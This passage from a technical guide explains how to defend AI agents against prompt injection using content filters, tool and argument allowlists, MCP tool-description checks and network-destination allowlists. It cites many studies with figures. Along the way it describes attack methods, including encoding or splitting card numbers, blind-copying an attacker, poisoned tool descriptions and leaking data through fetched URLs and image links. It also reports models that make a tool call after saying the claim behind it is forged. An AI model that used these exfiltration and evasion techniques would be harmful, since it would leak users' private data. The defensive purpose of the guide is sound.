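The study's largest effects were in a related defence, in which developers train the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions. Li and colleagues gave such models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An ordinary Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a method called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. Tool results also come late in an agent's prompt, so a similar bias could make an agent reject the tool results it needs.

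The same shortcut makes filters miss attacks. Wang and colleagues ran Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 tool results with instructions planted in them. When the planted instruction came with an emphatic demand to ignore everything before it, the filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without that demand, the filter cut the rate only from 34.4% to 33.8%. An attacker can therefore get past this filter by leaving out the demand, which lowers the unfiltered success rate by only about four percentage points.

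### Language models that cut text out

A larger language model can judge whether an instruction belongs in a document and remove it if it doesn't, so that the agent can continue with the rest. PromptArmor and DataFilter do this in different ways.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, use an ordinary model with no extra training. Each tool result goes through four steps before the agent receives it:

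1. The program asks the guard model whether the text contains a prompt injection.
2. If the answer is yes, the guard model copies out the injected passage.
3. The program builds a regular expression from the words of that copy, allowing any characters between them, because models often change spaces and punctuation when they copy.
4. The program deletes whatever the expression matches and passes on the rest.

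The wording of the question is the closest thing to a setting, because there is no score or threshold to adjust. The wording matters a great deal for weaker models. When Shi and colleagues used the term "prompt injection" without defining it, GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the injected texts. Adding a definition reduced that to 16% but raised the false positive rate from 0.06% to 11%.

Reported error rates on AgentDojo are very low with stronger guard models. GPT-4.1 flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones, while GPT-4o flagged 0.07% and missed 0.23%. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, the attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero, even though an attacker's goal counted as achieved if any one of four attacks worked. Larger models make better guards. In the open-weight Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-4.1, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model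 flagged 63% of clean results. When allowed to reason first, that small model missed 76% of contaminated results instead.

Wang and colleagues found no released code for PromptArmor, so they rebuilt it, and got weaker results. In their version, the guard sometimes explained where the injection was instead of copying it, which interfered with the matching, so they reworded their question to the guard. They were testing a rival to their own method, and their agent ran on GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.1. Even so, the loss of clean utility they measured deserves attention, because Shi and colleagues report utility only under attack.

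DataFilter is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Wang and colleagues trained solely to remove injections. It takes the user's instruction and the untrusted text, and outputs the text without the injection. It needs the instruction because many commands in documents are legitimate. For example, a user may want the list of tasks in an email headed "TODOs for the week". An early version that did not receive the user's instruction stopped every attack on AgentDojo by deleting anything that looked like a command, including the harmless ones.

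For training, they took 19,000 ordinary tasks and planted the instruction from one task in the data of another. The correct output was the original data. They also included clean texts to copy unchanged, and texts that broke off halfway, because early versions of the filter added a made-up ending after deleting an injection. When a tool returns structured data, the program filters each field separately and rebuilds the structure, so an edit can't break the format.

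| Filter (agent on GPT-4o) | InjecAgent, plain instruction | AgentDojo, most successful of four attacks | AgentDojo, clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 33.8% | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| PromptArmor, rebuilt | 11.2% | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 2.0% | 1.2% | 79.4% |

The first two columns of figures are attack success rates. Meta reports a much better result for Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, where it prevented 81% of attacks with a 3% loss in utility. A different threshold or mix of attacks could explain the gap.

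Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about half a second and less than a twentieth of a cent to each AgentDojo task. It does badly when the user's message is very long, so developers may have to extract the actual request. A filter that rewrites text, rather than only deleting parts of it, could also change a digit in an account number when it copies out an invoice. Ordinary code could guard against this by checking that everything in the output also occurs, in the same order, in the input.

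### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, 5 of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of hostile documents and flags 1% of clean ones.

Real alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 / 104.5 ≈ 4%

Hostile text is fifty times more common here than in the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, and still about 23 alarms go off for every real attack. In general, if π is the share of documents that are hostile, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of clean documents it flags, then

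precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f. For half the alarms in this example to be real, the filter could flag no more than about one clean document in 2,200.

Published precision figures usually come from test sets with a far higher share of attacks than an agent would encounter. Protect AI reports a precision of 91.6%, a recall of 99.7% and an accuracy of 95.3% on 20,000 prompts. These figures are consistent only if about half the prompts were hostile and the model flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. If only 5 in 10,000 documents were hostile, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.5%. At that share, PromptArmor's reported error rates would give a precision of 8% with GPT-4.1 and 42% with GPT-4o.

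Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what the filter does when it raises an alarm. If it aborts the task, it stops a hundred legitimate tasks for every four or five attacks it blocks. If it removes one paragraph, or holds a page until a slower model checks it, most false alarms do little harm. Either way, the filter reduces the share of hostile documents reaching the agent from one in 2,000 to about one in 20,000.

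### Security, usability and delay in a tutor

Maiorano compared several filters on the tutor's 480 queries. Maiorano's own pipeline adds checks on delimiters and structure to the pattern rules. The NeMo Guardrails toolkit used GPT-4.1 to judge each query in this test.

| Filter | Attacks missed | Ordinary questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
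| Maiorano's pipeline | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.031 | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | about 1,700 ms |

Maiorano argues for the pipeline because a tutor that turns away honest questions fails as a tutor, but the pipeline's real advantage is speed. At a threshold of 0.05, Prompt Guard 2 misses fewer attacks than the pipeline and blocks no more honest questions, which contradicts Maiorano's claim that no threshold lets it match the pipeline. The permissive NeMo setting is more secure than both without blocking any honest questions, but it is slow and expensive to run. Even the balanced setting cost $12.50 per thousand queries, and one query in twenty took more than 4.7 seconds.

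The zeros in the table are based on 111 questions. By Maiorano's calculation, a filter that blocks none of the 111 could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 2.7%, which is higher than the 1% in the 10,000-document example.

An attack can get past a filter and still fail. Maiorano sent the 171 queries that the pipeline missed to a tutor running GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. None produced solution code, though the check on the answers relied on pattern matching and may have missed subtle hints. The study covers only what students type to the tutor, not text planted in documents.

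### Filters on outgoing text

If an injection gets past the incoming filters, a second filter can still check what the agent sends for private data. This filter needs different detectors from the incoming ones. Prompt Guard 2, for example, screens prompts but not a model's responses, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*.

Google's hands-on lab *Securing a Multi-Agent System* uses a service with more than 150 detectors for sensitive data. For card numbers, a pattern finds strings of digits of the right length, and a checksum then rules out most order numbers and other accidental matches. Working from the right, the usual card checksum doubles every second digit, adds up all the resulting digits, and checks whether the total is divisible by 10. In the short number 1230, the 3 becomes 6 and the 1 becomes 2, and 0 + 6 + 2 + 2 makes 10, so it passes. Changing any one digit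 would make it fail. The checksum rejects nine out of ten random strings of digits.

Names have no checksum, so a detector has to rely on dictionaries and the surrounding words, and it will confuse some people's names with places or products. Access keys for software services are easier to detect when the issuer gives them a fixed prefix or length than when they are just random characters.

When a detector finds something, the program can block the message or mask the data. Students in Google's lab set up a rule that replaces the first twelve digits of a card number with # signs and leaves the last four, so a customer can still tell which card it is. Anything else the detectors find becomes "[redacted]". Masking lets the agent keep working after a false alarm, but it can also remove data the task needs, such as a delivery address.

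All these detectors depend on the data keeping its usual form, and an attacker who controls the agent can have the model change it:

- **Encoding.** If the model writes the card number in another alphabet of symbols, or as words, there is no string of sixteen digits for the pattern to find, and the checksum never runs. The filter can decode a few common schemes first, but the attacker can invent another.
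- **Splitting.** The model can send four digits in each of four emails. None of them contains a card number, and a filter that checks each message by itself has no way to put the pieces together.
- **Paraphrase.** "The customer on the corner of our street is two months behind on the mortgage" contains no name, number or key. It gives away a private fact to anyone who knows the street.

Outgoing filters work best against accidents, where the agent includes private data that nobody asked it to disguise. Restricting where the agent can send data doesn't depend on recognising that data. Outgoing filters also have to cover every route out, including the arguments of web requests, because an agent can leak a name in the address of a page it fetches as easily as in an email.

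### Google's Model Armor lab

The lab puts Model Armor, Google's filtering service, in front of a group of agents that write courses on any topic a user names. Students build it in this order:

1. They list the kinds of data to detect, including card numbers, names, addresses and security credentials, and write the masking rules.
2. They create a Model Armor template that uses both and also looks for prompt injections, malicious links and abusive language. They set the injection detector to its most sensitive level.
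3. They add code that sends the user's message to Model Armor before any agent receives it, and returns an error to the user if any detector finds a match.
4. They run the application and try four prompts.

Google warns in the lab's introduction that agents that crawl the web are vulnerable to indirect injection, but the code in step 3 sends only the user's message to the filter, so pages that an agent fetches reach the model unchecked. The agents' answers aren't checked either, although Google describes Model Armor as inspecting both prompts and responses, and the students' helper function can read the result of a response check.

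The code also fails open, so if Model Armor is unreachable or returns an error, the program logs the error and passes the message to the agents anyway. A comment in the code notes this and suggests failing closed (refusing the message) in a high-security application. The lab makes such an error likely because students create a template named "course-creator-security-policy", but the example settings they see just before running the application use "course-creation-template". If they copy the example, the program looks for a template that does not exist, and every message passes unfiltered.

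The masking rules never take effect either, because the program treats a match for sensitive data like any other match and rejects the whole message. Names are on the list of sensitive data, so the program could refuse a request for a course about a famous scientist because the request includes the scientist's name.

The four test prompts would reveal none of this. Two are harmless requests for a history of the Persian Empire and a short Python script. One asks for angry propaganda about people who indent code with spaces, and one asks how to exploit multi-agent systems. None tries to override an instruction or contains personal data, and no test plants an instruction in content that an agent will fetch. A misconfigured filter could appear to work, because the model might refuse the propaganda by itself. The service's monitoring page would show the mistake, because its count of blocked requests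 would stay at zero.

The program needs four short repairs. It should send each fetched page through the filter before adding it to the model's input, check the answer before sending it, pass on the masked text instead of rejecting the message, and stop when the service returns an error. Each repair needs its own test: in order, a page with a harmless planted instruction, an answer containing a fake card number, a question that includes a name, and a run with a deliberately wrong template name.

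### The case for a cheap first layer

Advocates of filters rarely present them as sufficient. Meta describes Prompt Guard as an additional layer that reliably blocks widely used techniques, and warns that attackers may design new ones to get past it. Advocates favour filters because they are fast and easy to add. A pattern rule takes a fraction of a millisecond and a small classifier less than a tenth of a second, and neither requires changing the agent or accessing its model's weights. Wang and colleagues add that redesigning the agent takes substantial engineering work and suits only some tasks, whereas a filter can go in front of any agent today.

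Filters also cover attacks that need no forbidden tool call, such as the false claim about a free subscription on Saxton's fake council page. A filter can remove that instruction before the model reads it.

Content filters are less effective against attackers who keep trying. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack adapted to DataFilter succeeded 83% of the time. A filter therefore helps most against copied and careless attacks, and it can't be the only defense for an agent that reads web pages and makes payments.

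Engineers can also run filters in sequence, from fastest to slowest. A fast classifier reads every document and passes only the flagged ones to a slower model, which clears most of the false alarms. In the example of the 10,000 documents, the slower model would read about 105. It can't catch an attack that the classifier missed, so the classifier's threshold for flagging should be low.

Meta also suggests using filters for monitoring. A filter that logs without blocking can show who is attacking an agent and how. Running it this way for a few weeks also lets the engineer measure the false-positive rate on the agent's real documents before the filter starts to interrupt anyone's work.

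## Allowlists of tools and arguments

An allowlist applies to the tool call that the model proposes, rather than to text as a content filter does. The program receives the call as structured data, looks up the tool's name in the list and, if it is there, checks each argument against the rules for that tool. It runs the function only if both checks pass. Otherwise it refuses the call and normally sends the model a short error in place of the tool's result, so the agent can carry on with the rest of its task.

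### The check before each call

This check has to run in code outside the model, because a model can recognise a trick and still act on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models make a tool call even after stating that the claim behind it is forged. In 25 of 509 executions in a fully logged run, a single response contained both the doubt and the call. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not make the call once they had detected a forgery, so the behaviour depends on the model.

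Developers rarely have to build the enforcement point from scratch, because most agent frameworks offer a hook that runs the developer's own function at a fixed point in the loop. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists such hooks in LangChain, CrewAI, Claude Code and Cursor, and in each of them the framework holds the tool call until the function returns its decision. This is worth testing in a lab with a hook set to refuse every call and a stub tool that prints a message. If the message still appears, the hook is observing calls without blocking them.

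*LLM Safety*, a 20-minute exercise from the course Tools in Data Science, implements three checks in a few lines of Python. The program first validates each call against a schema that names five tools and limits the single argument to 200 characters. It then asks for human approval if the call would send mail, delete something or make a payment. Finally, it checks the tool against an allowlist that permits only searching and summarising. Of the four sample calls, the program runs the search, blocks the deletion and the email for lack of approval, and rejects the call to an invented tool as malformed.

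The code mistakenly leaves mail off the allowlist, so the program would refuse an email even after a person had approved it. This error is on the safe side, and a user would soon report it. The bigger gap is that the program checks only an argument's length.

### Refusal by default

An allowlist blocks anything not listed, while a denylist lets through anything its author did not think to forbid. *Causality Laundering* (2026) includes a denylist in the first layer of a larger defence, blocking any path to the user's SSH keys, the system's password file or Amazon cloud credentials. Those entries make sense on almost any machine, but they do not cover a customer file in a company's own folder.

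People also complain when a missing allowlist entry stops their work, whereas nobody notices a missing entry in a forbidden list until an attacker uses the gap.

A missing rule can do as much damage as a missing entry. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a fully compromised model behind a strict set of rules, then removed rules at random. With every rule in place, the worst action in each run averaged 0.69 on a ten-point severity scale. When each rule had a one-in-five chance of being absent, the average rose to 1.62. With no rules it was 10, the same as with no defence. A tool that has no rule should therefore not run.

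Forbidden lists are still useful for carving exceptions out of a broad permission, such as one confidential subfolder inside a permitted folder. *ClawGuard* (2026) combines the two. For a tool name, file path or network destination x, with forbidden patterns B and permitted patterns W, its verdict is

V(x) = refuse, if x matches B; allow, if x matches W and not B; ambiguous, otherwise.

When a call contains several such items, the strictest verdict applies to the whole call. The developer still has to decide how to handle ambiguous calls, and refusal by default means refusing them.

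### A first allowlist for the support agent

Suppose the users of the support agent are staff who each look after certain customers. A first attempt at a policy for its four tools might look like this:

```
FOLDER     = "/srv/support/public"
RECIPIENTS = "billing@shop.example", "returns@shop.example"

allowed(call):
    read_file:   call.path starts with FOLDER
    query_db:    call.sql starts with "SELECT"
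    send_mail:   call.to contains one of RECIPIENTS
    fetch_page:  address_allowed(call.url)
    otherwise:   no

handle(call):
    try:       ok = allowed(call)
    on error:  ok = no
    log(call, ok)
    if ok:     run the tool
    else:      return "refused"
```

The line "otherwise: no" refuses calls by default, and "on error" makes the check fail closed. The rule for web addresses stands in for a list of network destinations, which has its own pitfalls.

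This policy blocks the attack from the hostile web page first at the customer file and again at the email, but its rules for paths, queries and recipients all have gaps.

### File paths

The first rule compares only the characters in a path, which may not show where the path leads. Two dots mean "go up one folder", and a link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file or folder somewhere else. The table compares three ways of testing the same paths.

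| Requested path | Starts with the folder's text | Compares whole folder names | Resolves the path, then compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| /srv/support/public/faq.txt | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| /srv/support/public-old/customers.csv | allowed | refused | refused |
| /srv/support/public/../private/customers.csv | allowed | allowed | refused |
| /srv/support/public/latest, a link to a private file | allowed | allowed | refused |

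Resolving a path means asking the operating system for the location it leads to after following every symbolic link and every `..`. The program should resolve the path, check that the permitted folder is one of the result's parent folders, and then open the resolved path instead of the one the model supplied.

Python programmers can easily stop at the middle method, because Python's function for testing whether one path lies inside another compares whole folder names and so seems correct. Gale (2024), in *GH-99334*, added a warning to Python's documentation that the function works only on the text of the paths, without checking the file system or treating `..` specially.

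Professional software has had the same flaws. The MCP project publishes reference servers for developers to copy, and one of them gives agents access to files in permitted folders. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), a July 2025 entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that this server could open unintended files if their path began with the same text as a permitted folder's path. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a second flaw in the server, in which links inside a permitted folder could lead to files outside it.

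The server did try to resolve links. *CVE-2025-53109*, an analysis by the security company Wiz, traces the second flaw to the error-handling code, which failed open by letting the path through when resolving a link produced an error. A lab test for this flaw needs a path that makes the resolver fail, because ordinary hostile paths would never reach the faulty code.

### Database queries

The second rule allows any command that begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data. This protects data from changes but doesn't keep it secret, because even a command that only reads can read every table the agent's database account can reach, including other people's customers and staff passwords.

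The database can also enforce read-only access itself, which is better than checking the first word of a query. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that uses Google's BigQuery database through an official MCP server. The server offers one tool that runs arbitrary SQL and another that can't change data or table structure. Stevens would use the cloud platform's access rights to keep the agent from using the unrestricted tool. A check inside the agent's program limits what a misled model can do, but other code in that program may be able to use any credential the agent holds.

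To protect confidential data, the developer can replace free-form SQL with named queries. The model chooses a name, such as "order_status", and supplies an order number. The program looks up the parameterised query the developer wrote for that name and fills in the number.

A fixed query can still return the wrong person's data. Feng and Baker-Robinson's repaired agent, for instance, runs one fixed query and will fetch anyone's password hash for anyone. The query therefore needs a condition on who is asking:

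```
order_status:
    SELECT status FROM orders
    WHERE order_id = :order_id
      AND handled_by = :user
```

The model fills in only the order number; the program takes the user from the login, and the model cannchange it. If the tool accepted the user's name as an ordinary argument, an injection could supply a different name. FinBot's file server needs a similar condition on deletions.

With named queries, an agent can answer only the questions that somebody anticipated. A list of ten queries won't work for data analysts, who ask something new every time. The developer can instead have the database apply each analyst's own access rights to every SQL query the agent sends. An injected query can then return only data the analyst could already look up.

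### Mail recipients and message bodies

The third rule checks whether the recipient field contains an approved address, so a field with two addresses passes if either one is on the list. Checking only how the domain ends doesn't help, because "notshop.example" also ends in "shop.example". A program should split the field into separate addresses and require each to match an entry exactly.

The check should also cover the cc and bcc fields. In FinBot's exfiltration lab, Oakley and Modalavalasa describe one way to leak data by emailing a genuine vendor and blind-copying the attacker. Aljumaily and colleagues include attacks that change the capitalization of an argument's name, so that a check for "cc" finds nothing while the mail tool still accepts "CC". Refusing any call with a field that the schema doesn't list prevents this bypass and similar ones.

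Even a perfect check on an email's recipient doesn't restrict what the body contains. The billing department may be entitled to see one customer's address but not another's medical note, and a recipient allowlist would let both messages through. The developer can limit the damage earlier by making the tools that read data apply the user's own access rights. The agent then never holds data the user isn't allowed to see, so an email sent because of an injection can't disclose it. For routine messages, the program can also supply the text from a template and let the model fill in an order number and a date.

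With these repairs the policy becomes longer but hardly more complicated:

```
read_file(path):
    real = resolve(path)
    require: FOLDER is a parent of real
    require: user may read real
    open real

query_db(name, values):
    require: name is in QUERIES
    require: values fit the fields and types of that query
    run the query with values and the logged-in user

send_mail(to, subject, body):
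    require: the call has no other fields
    require: every address in "to" equals one of RECIPIENTS
    send
```

### How much the argument checks add

To measure the difference that careful checks make, Aljumaily and colleagues built a simulated environment with 12 tools and 13 tasks. They collected 33 variants of attack calls that would do harm if they ran, including paths with dots in them, lists of recipients and look-alike domains. They compared an allowlist of tools, simple argument checks, hardened argument checks, and permissions narrowed to the task in hand. In a separate experiment, they tested each of these defences against 156 attacks with a real model, Qwen2.5-7B.

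| Check | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attack success rate with Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 86% | 99% |
| Allowlist of tools | 27 | 67% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 21% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 22% | 95% |
| Permissions for the task | 1 | 8% | 99% |

The allowlist of tools stopped few attacks on its own, because most of them misuse a tool that the agent is allowed to use. Simple argument checks stopped far more. Hardening those checks cut the number of variants they admitted from 18 to 6, but made no difference in the tests on a real model, Qwen, where the attacks were fixed and never varied the spelling of an argument. In simulation, an attacker who kept trying different spellings beat the simple checks in 85% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31%. An engineer who tests only with fixed attacks could wrongly conclude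 that resolving paths is unnecessary.

Aljumaily and colleagues note that the task permissions match the definition of an authorised call used for scoring, which partly explains the low figures for those permissions. In a real deployment, somebody has to work out the permissions and will make mistakes.

Restrictions can also help with ordinary work. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, completed 50% of its tasks with no defence and 71% with task permissions. It often made unauthorised calls even without an attacker, and the permission check stopped them.

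### Permitted calls that serve the attacker

Fourteen attacks on the two Qwen models got past the task permissions, all in the same task. In that task, the attacker gets the agent to write a false statement about pressure into a status report. The permissions allow this because the agent may write reports, the file is the right one, and the false statement goes in a free-text field. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further argument checks cannot remove this kind of attack. They also give the example of an email to an approved recipient with a phishing link in the body.

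Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack that involves no suspicious tool call. A user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains an instruction to recommend that hotel. The agent calls the search tool correctly but then follows the instruction in the listing and gives the user bad advice.

Developers can reduce this class of attack by removing free text from tool arguments. For example, a report tool could copy the pressure reading directly from the sensor, so that the model writes only the commentary. A reader who knows what the report should contain would still need to check that commentary.

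### AgentDojo's tool filter

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested an early allowlist for agents, the "tool filter", in AgentDojo. Before the agent read any outside data, the program gave the model the user's request and the full list of tools, and the model named the ones it needed. The agent could then use only those tools. For a request to summarise emails, it might get the tool that reads mail but not the one that sends it.

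The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many of the benchmark's user tasks only require reading data, while the attackers' tasks require writing or sending something. Shavit (2026) later rescored the published logs for 76 of the 97 tasks in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. On those tasks, attack success fell from 45.7% to 6.5% and clean utility rose from 67.1% to 69.7%, so the filter did not make the agent worse at ordinary work.

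When Shi and colleagues tested it in 2025, attack success was lower, at 0.79%, but the agent completed only 18.8% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 56% in the original test. Both changes would occur if the model chose too few tools. The filter's strictness isn't fixed, because the model writes the allowlist each time.

Debenedetti and colleagues also identified three situations in which the filter fails. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's. Sometimes the tools can't be chosen in advance because the result of one call determines what to do next. And if a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an injection can tell the agent to wait until a later task gives it the tool the attack needs.

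Later defences limit arguments and the order of calls as well as the choice of tools. Progent applies programmable rules to each call, IPIGuard holds the agent to a tool-call plan made in advance, and CaMeL also controls where data may flow. Shavit compared simplified versions of some of these ideas. In that work, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools and argument values it requires, and ordinary code checks every call against the list. The code refuses calls to unlisted tools but only flags calls with unexpected arguments for review.

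| Policy | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks with a refusal | Ordinary tasks with a refusal or a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| List of tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tools and arguments, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

The last row exempts calls that only look up the user's own mail, files or calendar. The exemption did not change attack success at the harmful step, since an attacker still has to send or change something after the lookup. Shavit calls this the best setting because it blocks only 8.8% of ordinary tasks. But the 4.3% attack success rate counts flagged calls as stopped, so a person or another program would have to review flagged calls in between 17% and 25% of ordinary tasks.

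These figures come from replaying old logs, not from running an agent with the checks in place. After a blocked call, a live agent might find another way to achieve the attacker's goal or the user's. Shavit also tried a live pilot with GPT-5.2, but the undefended agent ignored the injection in all 20 runs. The standard AgentDojo attack dates from 2024, and it can't be used to test a defence on a model against which it never succeeds.

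### FinBot's defence exercise

In the last lab of the FinBot workshop, a service checks each tool call before it runs. FinBot sends a message to the service at a web address that the participant has entered. According to Oakley and Modalavalasa, the message contains identifiers for the session and the workflow, the time, the tool's name and source, and the arguments, which for an email are the recipient, subject and body. The service replies "allow" or "block" and can add a reason for the log.

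Participants score when the service returns "block" for a call that changes an invoice's status to "approved". However, FinBot only records the verdict, and the tool still runs. The workshop's slides show a block verdict followed by "Invoice approval prevented", but participants who check the invoice will find that it was approved. Recording verdicts without enforcing them is useful for trying out a new rule or content filter, but it leaves the agent as exposed as before.

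The exercise is also easier than the real problem. The lab guide suggests triggering the check with a small invoice that the agent approves automatically, so a service that blocks every approval gets full marks, even though it would halt the company's payments. FinBot's policy calls for holding back invoices above $10,000 from low-trust vendors. The documented message has no field for a vendor's trust level, so the service would need to look up the invoice and the vendor in the company's records. It shouldn't accept an amount or a trust level from the model, which may be repeating what the vendor wrote.

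An instructor could turn this into a lab on enforcement with modest changes. FinBot would have to wait for the verdict, skip the tool after a "block", and treat a missing reply as a "block". Participants would then submit a small invoice from a trusted vendor and a large one from a vendor with low trust, and check the status of both in the database. A third run with the service switched off would show whether the check fails open.

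### Tool descriptions from outside servers

In FinBot's exfiltration lab, the attacker changes only the mail tool's description, so an allowlist that identifies tools by name still permits the tool. Agents that use outside MCP servers are open to the same attack, because each server supplies the descriptions of its own tools. *MCPGuard* (2025) criticises MCP for treating these descriptions as authoritative without offering a way to verify where they came from or whether anyone has altered them.

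*MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that attackers can put instructions in the descriptions of individual parameters as well as in the main description, or hide them from human reviewers with invisible characters. A description can take effect even if the agent never calls the tool. *MCPGuard* describes a tool whose description contains an instruction to run it before any other. A program should therefore refuse calls to unlisted tools and also remove their descriptions before the model reads them.

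Reviewing a server once is not enough, since its operator can change a tool's description at any time. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a security team that approves a server, which an attacker breaks into weeks later to rewrite the description of its file-reading tool. The remedies it lists include signed tool definitions, fixed versions and stored hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text that change whenever the text does. Scanners can automate part of this work. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a scanner called MCP-Scan searches descriptions for injected instructions before use and pins the tools that a developer trusts.

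The defence in *Causality Laundering* records a hash of each tool's input schema the first time the agent calls the tool, and refuses later calls if the schema has changed. This would catch an altered parameter description but miss the FinBot attack, because a tool's main description is separate from its input schema. It would also accept a tool that was hostile from the start. A safer procedure is to hash the complete definition when a person approves it, check the hash each time the program loads the tool, and withhold the tool if the hash has changed.

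*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) gives every server a closed list of permitted tools. The program checks the list at each call, regardless of which tools the server currently advertises, and does not contact a server that has no entry. If the list for a mail server contains only a search tool, an injected request to delete all messages fails before anything reaches the network.

A matching hash proves only that the tool's description is the one somebody approved. The server's operator can still change what the tool does, or return hostile text as its result, without changing the description. The agent's program can't inspect code that runs on someone else's machine, so it has to treat every result from that server as untrusted data and limit what it sends to the server in arguments.

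## Allowlists of network destinations

The support agent's policy still needs a rule for which web addresses the agent may fetch, because fetching an address can send out private data contained in it.

### How reading a page can send data

A web address can contain almost any text after the site's name, and the site receives that text with the request and commonly logs it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how attackers use this. An injection gets the model to request an address on the attacker's site that contains a private detail, and the attacker reads the detail in the log. A fetch tool can therefore send data out even if it can't upload files or fill in forms.

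Such requests look ordinary. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that legitimate applications also put encoded values in addresses, so a filter that looks for encoded text raises many false alarms. Even detailed logs tend to cut long addresses short, which hides the evidence, so a lab should log every address in full.

An agent can also leak data without calling a tool. Many chat interfaces display the model's answer as a formatted page, and the browser requests any image in it as soon as the answer appears. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes this problem in ChatGPT. *Takedown* (2025) reports it in a coding agent that displayed diagrams containing outside images without asking for approval. The enforcement point can't check these requests because the model never proposes a tool call.

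A link usually leaks data only when the user clicks it. The security company PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name) warns that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram remove that step by previewing links. The app requests the address to build the preview as soon as the agent posts its message. Developers can tell Slack not to preview links in messages that their program posts (Willison, 2024).

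In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to summarise pages with planted instructions. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of those runs its reply to the user looked harmless, so a user reading it would have had little chance to notice the request. The test favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the model's context and the system prompt contained no security advice.

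### Where to enforce the list

An engineer can put the list of permitted destinations in four places, and each misses some requests:

| Place | Requests it controls | Requests it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The fetch tool | Addresses that the model gives to this tool | Other tools, scripts, and whatever the user's browser loads |
| The page that shows the answer | Images and other content in the answer | The agent's own tool calls, and previews in other apps |
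| A proxy, a server that relays the agent's traffic | Connections that go through it | Programs that connect directly, and the user's browser |
| The operating system's sandbox | Connections from every process inside it | Processes outside it, and the user's browser |

On the answer page, the usual control is a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content. This policy doesn't stop a user from clicking a link, so some products also remove unapproved addresses from the answer. The workplace assistant Glean lets administrators either remove suspicious addresses or only flag them. With flagging, the answer reaches the user unchanged, and an image in it could still load.

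A proxy covers every tool that uses it, but a script can bypass the proxy unless a firewall blocks direct connections. When a connection is encrypted, the proxy can normally read only the name of the site, so it can't enforce a rule about the rest of the address unless it decrypts the traffic.

Lan and colleagues compared a domain allowlist with instructions to the model, using 30 runs for each. With a system prompt instructing the model never to obey web content, the agent still leaked data in 67% of runs. Marking the page as untrusted made no difference. The agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs with the allowlist, which blocked every attempt. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that no reasonable allowlist would include, so this was an easy test.

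Lan and colleagues also report no leaks with three filters that looked for suspicious features in the address, such as certain words or random-looking text. Those results are less convincing because attempted leaks also fell, from 100% of runs to 83%, 23% and 0%. The filters acted on calls that the model had already proposed, so they shouldn't have changed how often it tried. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text because of the monitoring, but a model can't react to a filter it knows nothing about. Some other difference between the runs may have stopped the attacks. Labs that repeat the experiment should record attempts as well as leaks.

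### Approved domains that pass data on

A domain list controls which site receives a request. The data can still reach someone else in several ways.

Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses. If the fetch tool checks only the first address and then follows redirects automatically, an approved site can send it to an attacker's address. Checking each new address against the allowlist before requesting it prevents this.

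An approved service can act as a relay if it fetches addresses on a visitor's behalf, for example to preview a page or analyse an image. Checking redirects doesn't catch this, because the service's own server makes the second request, which never passes through the agent's program.

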